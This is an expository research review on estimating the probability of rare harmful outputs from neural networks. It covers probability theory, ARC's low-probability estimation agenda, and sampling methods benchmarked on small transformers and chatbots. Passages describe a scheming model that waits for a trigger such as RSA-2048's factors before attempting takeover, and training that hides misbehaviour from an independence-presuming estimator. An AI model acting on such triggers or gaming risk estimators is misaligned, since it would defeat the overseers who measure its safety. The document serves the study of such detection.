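Scott Garrabrant and colleagues obtained stronger results in *Logical Induction* (2016). Each day, their algorithm prices mathematical statements as if selling tickets that pay a dollar if the statement is true. It sets the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. They prove that the prices converge and that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. Suppose an endless series of statements about remote digits of π is true one time in ten, and no efficient trader can find a pattern in which ones are true. The prices of new statements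 then approach ten cents, even if checking each statement would take far longer than pricing it. Under the same conditions, for an endless series of functions generated like f, the price of "this function has a 1" would approach 50 cents.

These guarantees apply in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues give no useful limit on how long that is. The guarantees therefore don't establish how good the probability is for one particular network, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. Christiano and colleagues also point out that such a system would not automatically become more confident in the twin prime conjecture after encountering the usual heuristic argument for it. It would start relying on arguments of that type only after many of them had led to accurate predictions.

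A gambler with limited computing power can also lose to someone who knows more. Suppose a ticket pays N dollars if a single random query to f returns 1. At a probability of 1/(2N), the ticket is worth 50 cents. But the builder of f may know whether it has a 1. In the scrambling construction, for instance, the builder can pick a string, scramble it and use the result as the target. If the builder sells tickets only for functions that are 0 everywhere, a gambler who pays 50 cents a ticket loses it every time. The gambler's belief was reasonable for a function drawn directly from the random process, but an informed seller's willingness to sell is evidence that f has no 1.

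### Statistical laws and single cases

In *Probable Probabilities*, the philosopher John Pollock (2007) bases his defense of the presumption of independence on general probabilities, which concern kinds of things, rather than on degrees of belief. In one example, 9 percent of cars of a fictional make have defective door locks. If an inspector finds a defective lock on a particular car, the probability for that car becomes 1, but the general probability remains 9 percent.

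Pollock defines the general probability that a G is an F as the proportion of physically possible Gs that are Fs. Because merely possible cases count, a coin can be fair even if someone flips it once and then destroys it. He calls this "nomic" probability, and *The theory of nomic probability* presents it as the kind that appears in statistical laws of nature.

Direct inference applies a general probability to a single case. Someone who knows only a car's make gives it a 9 percent chance of having a defective lock. More specific information can defeat this conclusion. In an example from Pollock, with figures chosen only for illustration, 80 percent of vertebrates are fish and 15 percent are more than a year old. If we presume independence, we estimate that 12 percent of vertebrates are fish more than a year old. If we then learn that 20 percent of aquatic animals are more than a year old,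 the estimate rises to 16 percent, because all fish are aquatic.

Pollock argues for presuming independence by counting subsets. The subsets of a set of 10 million objects range in size from 0 to 10 million, but 99 percent of them have a size within 0.08 percent of 5 million, because there are so many more ways to choose about half the objects. Overlaps between subsets cluster in a similar way. If two subsets each contain 1 percent of a million inputs, independence would mean an overlap of exactly 100 inputs. About 95 percent of all such pairs have an overlap between 80 and 120, and the relative spread shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Pollock proves this for any fixed proportions and extends it to infinite sets, where the share of pairs that are independent to within any given margin is 1. He concludes that it is reasonable to expect independence until there is a reason not to.

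The theory also covers some of the exceptions. Suppose A and B have frequencies r and s, and both can occur only when a third condition D, with frequency g, holds. Pollock shows that the expected joint frequency is then rs/g instead of rs. In the three-bit network, both hidden units require x₂ = 1, so r = s = 1/4 and g = 1/2. The formula gives 1/8, which is the true joint frequency. To use this correction, a person must know a specific D. Knowing only that some such condition exists isn't enough, because one nearly always does, such as "A or B".

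Direct inference needs a further restriction to rule out descriptions such as "is this very network, or is a network that never gives harmful outputs". The network fits this description, and nearly everything that fits it is harmless, so direct inference would suggest that the network is harmless. Pollock blocks such inferences by requiring properties to be projectible, Nelson Goodman's term for properties suitable for generalising from one case to another. Pollock concedes that nobody has a good analysis of which properties are projectible.

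He also considers the objection that the cases people care about tend to be highly structured, so all of them might be exceptions. This is a serious possibility for networks. There are 2^(2³⁰⁰) different yes-or-no properties of a 300-bit input, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A network design with a trillion 16-bit weights allows at most 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) networks, so these networks can compute only a vanishing share of the properties. The result about almost all pairs of properties would still hold even if every pair that these networks can compute were far from independent.

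Pollock replies that the probability of an arbitrary set of cases falling entirely among the exceptions is zero, and that provisional reasoning can't have a better guarantee. But he is again counting all sets of cases equally, while training favours particular ones. He recognises a similar limit on a simpler principle, which he derives by counting subsets, that the default frequency of any property is 1/2. He notes that people seldom ask about a frequency unless they have reason to expect a different value. A network's designers have such a reason, because they know that its units share inputs and that training adjusted them together.

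The general probability for the function f is 1/(2N), because a random query to a function from this process returns 1 with that frequency. Direct inference then gives 1/(2N) for the particular function, until someone learns more about it. But Pollock defines a single-case probability as a proportion of the possible worlds that fit everything the person knows. A given formula has the same satisfying assignments in every possible world, so once the person knows the formula for f, the single-case probability that f has a 1 is either 0 or 1. The inference to 1/2 may be reasonable, but its conclusion is false, so Pollock's theory does not avoid the problem Savage raised.

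### An output judged by its errors

One can also treat an estimator as a procedure that returns numbers, and judge it by how far those numbers are from the truth, without interpreting them as probabilities. Christiano and colleagues partly adopt this view. They still interpret an estimate as a "subjective expected value", but they don't require estimates to be calibrated, so statements given a 30 percent probability need not turn out true 30 percent of the time.

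Whether 1/(2N) is a good output depends on how one scores errors. Its average squared error is lower than that of 0, but all numbers from 0 to 1/N have the same average absolute error, because moving the estimate towards one of the two possible frequencies moves it equally far from the other. If only exactly correct answers count, 0 and 1/N are each right half the time, and 1/(2N) is never right. A safety team that considers underestimates three times as bad as overestimates of the same size should report 1/N.

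An estimator judged this way can return numbers that cannot be frequencies. The Alignment Research Center describes a method for 3-CNFs that makes a separate estimate for each variable, based on how often the formula negates it, and combines the estimates by linear regression. Over random formulas, this method has a lower average squared error than an estimate based on the number of true variables, but some of its estimates are below 0 or above 1. Clamping them to between 0 and 1 would lose other desirable properties.

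Christiano and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require knowing the true answers. They would collect quantities for which an informal argument suggests a value and a large revision would be surprising. Given a formal version of the argument, a good estimator should return roughly that value, even when opponents add misleading arguments. One example is the probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for SHA-256. Arguments that change it by about 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find, but a valid argument for a change as large as 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery in code-breaking. They also suggest keeping a private set of test cases, because anyone could write the expected answers for a known list into the estimator.

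They have some evidence that such arguments are widely available. They randomly sampled from the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because they had no formal standard and had to judge the arguments themselves. The figure also doesn't measure how often the arguments lead to correct conclusions.

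A good record on test problems is a reason to trust the estimator on similar problems. To apply that record to a trained network, someone has to decide which problems count as similar.

### Choosing the class

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One thing belongs to many classes, and the probability depends on which class one uses. Suppose a formula has 20 clauses of three variables each, and the variable x₁ appears in all of them without negation. Over formulas with random signs, the average share of assignments that satisfy the formula is (7/8)²⁰, or 6.9 percent. If we keep the signs of x₁ as they are and randomise only the others, the average changes. When x₁ is true, all 20 clauses hold. When it is false, each clause depends on its other two variables and holds with probability 3/4, so all 20 hold with probability (3/4)²⁰, or 0.3 percent. The average over this narrower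 class is therefore 50.2 percent. Both averages are correct, and the formula belongs to both classes.

Alan Hájek argues in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every account of probability that gives real guidance faces some version of the reference class problem, not only accounts that define probability as frequency. He divides the problem into two parts. The first is which number is the probability, and he answers that probabilities are always relative to a condition, so there is no single number. The second is which condition to use when making a decision, which he considers unsolved. A report on a network should therefore state the class along with the average, but stating the class doesn't show that the average is a good basis for action.

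A common rule, which Pollock traces to Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which good statistics exist. This doesn't help when two classes give different answers and neither contains the other. Pollock's own theory resolves some of these cases by presuming independence again, at a different point. Suppose 10 percent of a population have a disease, and a positive result on either of two tests raises the probability to 40 percent. The odds of having the disease start at 1 to 9, and one positive result multiplies them by six, to 2 to 3. If the tests are independent both among people with the disease and among people without it, two positive results multiply the starting odds by 36, to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 percent.

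We can narrow a class of formulas or networks until it contains only the one we are studying. The class average is then the exact input frequency, but computing it is the original problem.

Narrowing the class selectively is also dangerous. Number theorists often use Harald Cramér's random model of the primes, which puts each whole number x in a random set with probability 1/ln x, and correct it for known facts about divisibility. But Christiano and colleagues warn that if any proven property of the primes may define the class, a person can reach any conclusion they like by picking the right property.

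The main objection to using a broad class for a trained network is that training selected the network's weights for good performance, rather than drawing them at random. The Alignment Research Center agrees that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate, even if someone could calculate the random average exactly. Its example is an AI system that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain formula. (7/8)^C is a reasonable estimate of the risk if the formula came from a random process, but it could be far too low if training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it.

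The Center replies that information about the selection exists, and an estimator could use it. The training process selected the formula, so at least one process that takes no more compute than training had the necessary information. The Center hopes to run a second process alongside training. It would start with the estimate for a random network, then revise it step by step to include everything that went into producing the trained one. The Center's goal is to detect whether a network sometimes acts catastrophically on purpose. It doesn't expect to estimate every function accurately, which is at least NP-hard.

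Winer's overview for ARC describes the related idea that an unusual set of weights may be a typical draw from some other distribution. The task is then to describe that distribution in a way that captures the network's structure and leaves only unremarkable details to chance. He expects this to require watching the network during training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were disguised this way, studying the finished network would not reveal its structure, but someone who had watched the structure form might still know about it.

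The reply depends on being able to stop at a useful point. Winer mentions AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. But to use this description, someone would have to repeat the training, and they would then have the same network and still not know its input frequencies. Winer suggests using a series of longer programs that run faster, so that an estimator can use as much of the structure as the available compute allows. He says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag".

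Training does draw at random from one class, the networks that the same procedure would produce from different seeds, because the initial weights usually come from a random number generator. This class has a true average harm rate, but finding it would require training many networks or having a good theory of training. If the developer trains ten networks and releases the one that does best on safety tests, the released network is again not a random member of the class.

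### One function and many queries

The difference between these readings matters most when the same network receives many queries. Suppose N is large and f receives 10N random queries. If f had a frequency of 1/(2N), the probability of getting at least one 1 would be 1 − e⁻⁵, or 99.3 percent. But for the gambler, f has an even chance of never returning 1, so the probability is just under 50 percent. The expected number of 1s is five in both cases.

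If each of the 10N queries instead goes to a newly generated function, the probability of at least one 1 is 99.3 percent. Someone can therefore reasonably use the class average to predict the total over many different functions. But a company that deploys one network to all its users has to allow for the possibility that the expected harm is the average of two equally likely outcomes, no harm and twice the expected harm.

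Test results also affect the two probabilities differently. If 3N random queries to f all return 0, the gambler's probability that f has a 1 falls from 50 percent to about 5 percent, and the expected frequency falls by the same factor. Someone who had established a frequency of 1/(2N) would have no reason to change it, since a function with that frequency would return only 0s in 22 percent of tests of that length.

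Someone who treats 1/(2N) only as the output of an estimator with small squared errors can't derive either 50 percent or 99.3 percent from it. They would also need to know how the possible frequencies of f are distributed, which can't be determined from a single estimate.

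## Estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs

When a harmful output is too rare to count, a safety team may still be able to measure how often each of the conditions that together produce it occurs in the inputs. The team then estimates the output's probability by combining these input frequencies with a presumption about how often the conditions coincide. The estimate may depend almost entirely on that presumption.

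### Twenty features with one cause

The Alignment Research Center's detector triggers only when twenty features are active at once. Each feature is active on 1/100 of inputs, so presuming independence gives a probability of (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰ that the detector triggers. Ten thousand runs are enough to measure each feature's frequency to within about 10 percent, but they provide no evidence that multiplying the twenty frequencies gives the right probability.

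Suppose the features are independent except for one common cause. Something in the input, present once in a million inputs, switches on all twenty.

| Size of a group of features | Whole group active, if independent | Whole group active, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 1.0001 × 10⁻² |
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |

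The common cause raises each feature's marginal frequency by only one part in ten thousand, but the joint frequency of all twenty to at least one in a million. Measuring the single features more precisely can't reveal this, because 1.0001 percent is as plausible a frequency as 1 percent. Checking one pair for correlation could reveal it in principle, but detecting a 1 percent excess in a frequency of 10⁻⁴ takes about 400 million runs, whereas three million ordinary runs have a 95 percent chance of including the cause itself.

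A common cause with a frequency of 10⁻⁹ would probably also go undetected in those runs, and the estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ would then be too low by a factor of 10³¹. Someone who thinks there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a common cause with frequency 10⁻⁶ should expect a joint frequency of about 10⁻⁹. They could report 10⁻⁴⁰ as an expected value only if they put the chance that independence fails at no more than about 1 in 10³⁴.

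### Three events known to be independent

This problem doesn't arise for the Alignment Research Center's detector with three conditions, each with a frequency of 10⁻⁶. The investigators have established that the conditions are independent, so the joint frequency really is 10⁻¹⁸.

The investigators still have to measure the three marginal frequencies. Measuring each with a relative error of 10 percent takes about 10⁸ runs, and they can use the same runs for all three. The product then has a relative error of about 17 percent, and reducing that to 10 percent takes 3 × 10⁸ runs. With the Center's figure of three million runs, each condition would appear only about three times, and the typical error of the product would be larger than the product itself. There would also be a 14 percent chance that at least one condition never appeared, which would make the estimate zero. Direct sampling would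 need far more runs than either figure, about 10²⁰ for 10 percent accuracy.

The investigators need extremely strong grounds for assuming independence. A common cause with a frequency of 10⁻¹⁵ would make the joint frequency a thousand times larger than it would be under independence, and there is only a one-in-ten-million chance that such a cause would occur in 10⁸ runs. Only an argument about the network and D could rule it out.

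### Three traits in ten thousand prompts

David Matolcsi, who spent a year working on the Center's theoretical agenda, gives an example in *Low Probability Estimation* where no such argument is available. Suppose analysis shows that a chatbot behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. The team can process only 10,000 prompts, and each trait appears in two of them.

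Presuming that the three traits are independent gives an estimate of (2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, the frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁴, 25 million times higher. For a chatbot that receives a million prompts a day, the first figure means one catastrophe about every 340 years, and the second means 200 a day.

The sample contains a little evidence about which is closer. If the traits were independent, the chance of finding any prompt with two of them would be about one in 800, so even one overlap would be strong evidence against independence. Finding no overlap would be much weaker evidence for independence, because seeing each trait only twice is not enough to rule out a substantial correlation.

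Studying the chatbot more closely may not help, because the correlation is in the prompts people write. Suppose a network outputs x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃, and each input bit is 1 on 2 in 10,000 inputs. The output is 1 with frequency 8 × 10⁻¹² if the bits are independent, and 2 × 10⁻⁴ if they are always equal. The weights are the same in both cases, so even a perfect analysis of them couldn't show which frequency is correct.

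### Knowing as much as the model does

According to Matolcsi, the Alignment Research Center accepts that nobody can estimate such a frequency precisely from the model, but holds that an estimator only needs to match the model. If the weights encode a correlation between untrue and unkind prompts, the estimator should find and use it. If they don't, the estimator doesn't need to account for the correlation. The Center similarly hopes to detect deceptive models by understanding the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does.

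Matching the model is already hard, because networks often infer one fact from many signs. A chatbot might conclude that a user is a child from the spelling, a mention of homework and a complaint about a teacher. An estimator that misses the common cause multiplies the frequencies of these signs, so it underestimates how often they occur together, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of signs. A general objection to the Center's approach is that such inferences are probably common in trained networks, and especially likely in a model that double-checks before doing something drastic.

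Ignoring correlations can also make a risk look too high. Suppose a chatbot writes recipes for poisons only in fiction and always gets them wrong. An estimator that treats "contains a recipe" and "is accurate" as independent will predict some working recipes, although the chatbot never produces one.

In both examples, the weights could contain the missing connection, so an estimator that matched the model should find it. Matolcsi considers this standard reasonable but doubts that meeting it would help predict accidental misbehaviour. He expects that, in most cases, a model contains no information of any kind about how often it will encounter inputs that make it behave badly.

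Matolcsi also finds the standard unclear. On one interpretation, the model's knowledge consists of probabilities that training shaped because they mattered for performance, so the estimator needs the information the training algorithm had. Matolcsi writes that he tried hard to understand this idea during his year at the Center and still can't explain it. On another interpretation, a scheming model has its own probability that the signal it is waiting for will arrive, and the estimator should extract that probability. But the model uses it when planning, and Matolcsi doesn't see how tracking activations across many inputs would reveal it. He regards this as the older problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

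Matolcsi takes an extreme example from Paul Christiano, who started the Center's agenda. An AI system behaves well until it reads the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, and then attempts a takeover. If the input distribution includes random guesses at a factor, a correct guess has a frequency of around 10⁻³⁰⁵. Even a perfect estimate of the catastrophe's frequency would be too small to affect training, although it may be certain that the system will read the factors one day. Matolcsi says that the Center acknowledges the problem and that he knows of no proposed solution.

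He is more hopeful about using estimates only as a training signal. An attacker would search for input distributions with a high estimated risk, and training would then lower the estimates. But training could lower them by exploiting the estimator's presumptions. Suppose a network misbehaves when one feature with a frequency of 10⁻⁶ is active. If training replaced that feature with twenty features that were each more common but still all became active on the same inputs, an estimator that presumed independence could give an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰, although the network would misbehave as often as before.

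### Reweighting real runs

Importance sampling avoids having to guess a joint frequency. It draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which the event is more common, and corrects for the change:

P(C(M(x)) = 1) = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × C(M(x)).

Here p(x) is the probability of input x under D, and the ratio p(x)/q(x) is the input's weight. The formula is exact if q gives positive probability to every input that has the property and has positive probability under D.

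Suppose a network produces a harmful output only when twenty random input bits are all 1. The frequency is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If we make each bit 1 with probability 0.9, all twenty are 1 on about 12 percent of runs, and each of those runs has a weight of 7.8 × 10⁻⁶. With a thousand runs, we can then estimate the frequency to within about 8.5 percent. Ordinary sampling would need 145 million runs for the same accuracy.

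Choosing q requires a guess about the network, in this case that 1s are dangerous. A bad guess doesn't change the average of the estimates, but it increases their spread, which can be a serious problem in practice. Suppose the network is also harmful when all twenty bits are 0, so the true frequency is twice as high. The new distribution produces twenty 0s with probability 10⁻²⁰, and such a run would have a weight of about 10¹⁴. A thousand runs will almost certainly not include one, so the estimate will be about half the true frequency, with a misleadingly small standard error. The average over all possible draws is correct only because it includes these extremely rare runs, as in Basu's circus.

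### Wu and Hilton's comparison

Wu and Hilton compared reweighting with methods that extrapolate from the network's activations. They used three small transformers, the design behind most language models. These had one, two and four layers, and each had activation vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. All three were trained on web text and code.

The eight input distributions produced strings of 21 to 34 tokens, with all but a few fixed tokens drawn independently. Besides random hexadecimal characters and the "screamed" prompts, they included capitalised word fragments from code, code ending with a colon, code starting with "if", English words, Spanish words and a pattern of the form "A for … R for …". Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four of the distributions, finalised them before testing the other four, and found similar results on both sets.

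The targets for each model and distribution were generally 256 tokens chosen at random from those the model ranked first on between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ of inputs. Two combinations had fewer than 256 such tokens. Each method could run the model about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, too few for most of the targets to appear even once in ordinary sampling. The reference values came from 4.3 billion runs, so they are accurate to about half a percent at 10⁻⁵ but only to about 50 percent at 10⁻⁹, where a target appeared about four times.

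Two of the four methods use importance sampling. The gradient method calculates how much each possible token, at each position, tends to raise the target token's logit, which is the model's score for it. It makes tokens that tend to raise the logit more likely, but still draws the token at each position independently, so it can miss combinations, such as two tokens that matter only when they are the same. The random-walk method can find these because it changes one token at a time and favours whole inputs with a high target logit.

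Quadratic logit decomposition instead presumes that two parts of the model's final activation vector are independent. It records this vector, just before the logits, on n ordinary inputs. It rescales the vectors so that different directions are uncorrelated, then splits each into a component a along one direction and a remainder b. The direction is that of the shortest rescaled vector that makes the target the top prediction. The method then pairs every a with every b and calculates the share of pairs that would produce the target. With n = 65,536, there are 4.3 billion pairs, but sorting avoids the need to check each one.

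If a and b are independent and contribute about equally to the output, the method needs about 1/√p runs to detect an event of frequency p, or about 32,000 runs for p = 10⁻⁹. In Wu and Hilton's example where b counts twice as much as a, it needs about 100,000 runs. If only a affects the output, pairing gives no advantage, and the method needs a billion runs.

The whole gain comes from pairs that no input produced, so the estimate can be wrong even when a and b are uncorrelated. Suppose (a, b) takes the values (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3) equally often, and the target appears when a + b exceeds 5. The true frequency is 0, but one of the 16 pairs combines a = 3 with b = 3, so the estimate is 1/16. Now suppose (a, b) is (0, 0) half the time and otherwise takes the values (3, 3), (3, −3), (−3, 3) and (−3, −3) equally often. The components are again uncorrelated and the estimate is still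 1/16, but the true frequency is 1/8.

Wu and Hilton included Gaussian logit difference as a simple baseline. This method measures the mean and spread of the gap between the highest logit and the target's logit. It then treats the gap as Gaussian and uses the tail to estimate how often the gap falls to zero.

They scored the methods with the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true frequency p and an estimate r is

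p/r − ln(p/r) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of p to r, so it treats common and rare targets alike. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinitely much. Because several methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted the outputs with a fitted formula, testing it each time on a token they had left out of the fit. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

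| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gradient importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best for every model size. The gradient method did better on the smallest model and the random walk on the larger two, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. There were exceptions. On Spanish words, quadratic logit decomposition beat the random walk for all three models. None of the methods was very accurate. An estimator would get a loss of 1.48 if every estimate were about four times too low, or about eleven times too high.

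Quadratic logit decomposition improved with more runs but levelled off at a worse score than the sampling methods. Wu and Hilton conclude that the presumption of independence limits the method, because the error from an unequal split between a and b should disappear with enough runs.

Parulekar and Liu criticise the scoring because fitting the adjustment requires the true frequencies, which nobody would have for a deployed model. They propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. They also note that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and so returns zero.

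The two kinds of method can fail on different problems. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, importance sampling would return zero, because nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen hash. Wu and Hilton point out that treating the output as random still gives the usual estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* adds that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten the two it tested. The Center didn't implement them because it was more interested in estimates that don't require finding a harmful input.

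Matolcsi calls the experiment a negative result for the Center's methods and doubts that they can extend to realistic questions. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least a hundred words ending in "I want to kill you". So many unlikely stories could end this way that he can't see how anyone would estimate their total probability.

Someone who can read the model's token probabilities can estimate the chance that an answer ends with the phrase, even if the phrase never appears in the sample. They can generate ordinary answers and, at each point past the required length, calculate the chance that the model would continue with exactly that phrase and stop. They then add these chances along each answer and average the totals over many answers. The estimate is right on average, but it will usually be too low if most of the probability comes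 from a few strange stories that the sample misses.

### Sampling rare answers from larger models

Wu and Hilton varied the prompt and held the answer fixed. Most later work instead fixes the prompt and estimates how often random token choices lead to a harmful answer.

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to this problem by making an unsafe version of the model. They compute the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model generates text. The altered model produces harmful answers much more often. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

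If the altered model differs too much from the original, a few answers get huge weights and dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' token probabilities and switch back to the original after a set number of tokens. They choose the strength of the alteration, the blend and the switching point using a tenth of the requests. If the original makes up 10 percent of the blend, each token can multiply an answer's weight by at most 10. Fifty tokens could still multiply it by 10⁵⁰, which is one reason to switch back early.

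With 1,000 samples for each of 313 harmful requests, most estimates agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Angell and colleagues also tested it on flattery and made-up facts, using two models and 20 leading questions for each trait, and it worked for both. The method requires access to the model's weights. A second language model judges the answers, so its mistakes affect the estimates.

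These comparisons leave out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples, so they can't confirm the smallest estimates. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². The most dangerous of 25 harmless-looking rewordings had an estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻³. If users were equally likely to use each of the 26 wordings, the average would be at least about 6 × 10⁻⁵, more than ten million times the estimate for the original. For a safety team, leaving out the rewordings would therefore matter far more than an error in the estimate for the original.

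In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) reweight samples without building an unsafe model. They studied an eight-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and treated text too difficult for children as the unwanted behaviour. Their main results come from a single prompt, the opening of a story about a rhinoceros. Their sampler repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, generates a new ending and accepts or rejects it by a rule that favours difficult text. They ran the sampler with several strengths of this bias and combined the reweighted results.

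Dorman and colleagues compared about seven million stories made in this way with 4.1 million ordinary ones, using roughly the same number of tokens. The reweighted samples reached probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller than the ordinary ones did. The distribution of difficulty scores was strongly non-Gaussian, so a Gaussian would have fit its tail poorly. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the tail estimates by nearly 100%, and Dorman and colleagues consider these estimates reliable only to about an order of magnitude. The reweighted samples also revealed an unexpected failure. Some of the highest scores came from text that repeated "ru" dozens of times, to which the model assigned a fairly high probability although its training stories contained nothing like it.

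In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically move their sampling budget towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Weighted ensemble methods generally may replace an unfinished run with ten copies, each with a tenth of its weight, which then continue separately. Copying gives the rare event more chances to appear, and because the total weight stays the same, it doesn't change the estimate on average.

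All of these methods need a signal to guide the search. The best signal would be the exact probability that an unfinished answer will end in the event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that, before the first token, this probability is the number to be estimated. Learning the signal from examples is also hard, because an event with frequency μ appears only once in about 1/μ ordinary runs. The paper therefore uses an imperfect signal and keeps it separate from the definition of the event, so a poor signal wastes runs but doesn't change which event's probability is being estimated.

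### Assuming the shape of the tail

Other methods extrapolate from less extreme cases. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) test at most a thousand queries and try to predict how likely the most dangerous query among tens of thousands is to produce a certain harmful answer. They measure the probability of that answer for each test query, often by computing the probability the model assigns to one specific sentence. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. They then extend the line to make the forecast.

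Suppose one query in a hundred has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in a thousand has at least 10⁻³. On the fitted line, the exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 10⁻¹·⁵, or 3 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 18 percent. If the worst query in the test had happened to have a probability of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³, the last forecast would have been 1.7 percent, so a single query can change the forecast about tenfold.

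Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. Another model generated 100,000 queries per substance. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for forecasts that assumed the scores of all queries followed a Gaussian. Their method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, and the Gaussian forecasts did so 72 percent of the time.

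They justify the straight line with extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in large samples follow one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. They assume that the pattern here is the Gumbel and that the ten highest scores already follow it. They also assume that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. If one query in 20,000 used an entirely different kind of trick, a test of a thousand queries would probably include no examples of it.

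Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer by multiplying the chances that each query produces none and subtracting the product from one. They can treat the answers as independent because the model samples each one separately once the queries are fixed. Angell and colleagues use a similar product for the worst of n new queries, which is justified by their assumption that the queries are independent draws from one distribution. Neither calculation requires a guess about the network, because independence follows from how the answers or queries are drawn.

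An investigator can also extrapolate between models by blending a safety-trained model with a less safe version, measuring the harm rate where it is high, and following the trend back to the safety-trained model. Suppose the rate is 10 percent, 1 percent and 0.1 percent at three equally spaced blends, and the safety-trained model is the next step. A straight line on a logarithmic scale then predicts a rate of 0.01 percent for that model. But the two models may fail in different ways. If the safety-trained model also produces a kind of harmful output that the less safe version doesn't, and does so in 0.1 percent of answers, the true rate will be about eleven times the estimate.

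Parulekar and Liu combine sampling with an assumed distribution. Their method starts with activations that give the target token a low score and raises the score threshold in steps. At each step, it keeps the activations that pass and generates variations of them. The estimate is the product of the shares that pass, so nine steps that each let a tenth through would give an estimated frequency of 10⁻⁹. Multiplying the shares doesn't require presuming that the steps are independent, because each share is measured among the cases that passed the previous step.

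However, the variations come from a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to the activations, and some may correspond to no real input, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on that fit. When underestimates and overestimates are penalized about equally, the method beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate.

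### What to report with a tail estimate

Someone who reports a tail estimate should state the input distribution, what they measured, what they presumed, and the range of frequencies that would be possible without that presumption. The input distribution includes the prompts' wording and whether the random seed varied.

Suppose quadratic logit decomposition gives a probability of 10⁻⁸ for a token on random hexadecimal strings, and the token never came first in the 65,536 runs. A full report would include the estimate's presumption that one component of the final activations is independent of the rest. Without that presumption, we can conclude from the runs only that the frequency is below about 5 × 10⁻⁵, at 95 percent confidence, and it could be zero.

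If importance sampling gives 10⁻⁸ instead, the investigators have found inputs that produce the token, so the frequency can't be zero. They can also calculate a lower limit without presuming anything about the network, provided they know the importance weights exactly. The estimate is never negative and is right on average, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds twenty times the true frequency at most 5 percent of the time. The true frequency is therefore at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, at 95 percent confidence. They can't get an upper limit this way, because the search may have missed a region of harmful inputs, so they still need ordinary runs on D.

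When a forecast is based on a fitted tail, its range can be very wide without the presumed tail shape. After testing a thousand random queries, a team can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.3 percent of all queries are more dangerous than the worst one it found. Among 90,000 queries in deployment, up to about 270 could therefore be more dangerous. Without the presumed tail shape, the test sets no limit on how dangerous they could be.

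## Estimators that are accurate on average over random networks

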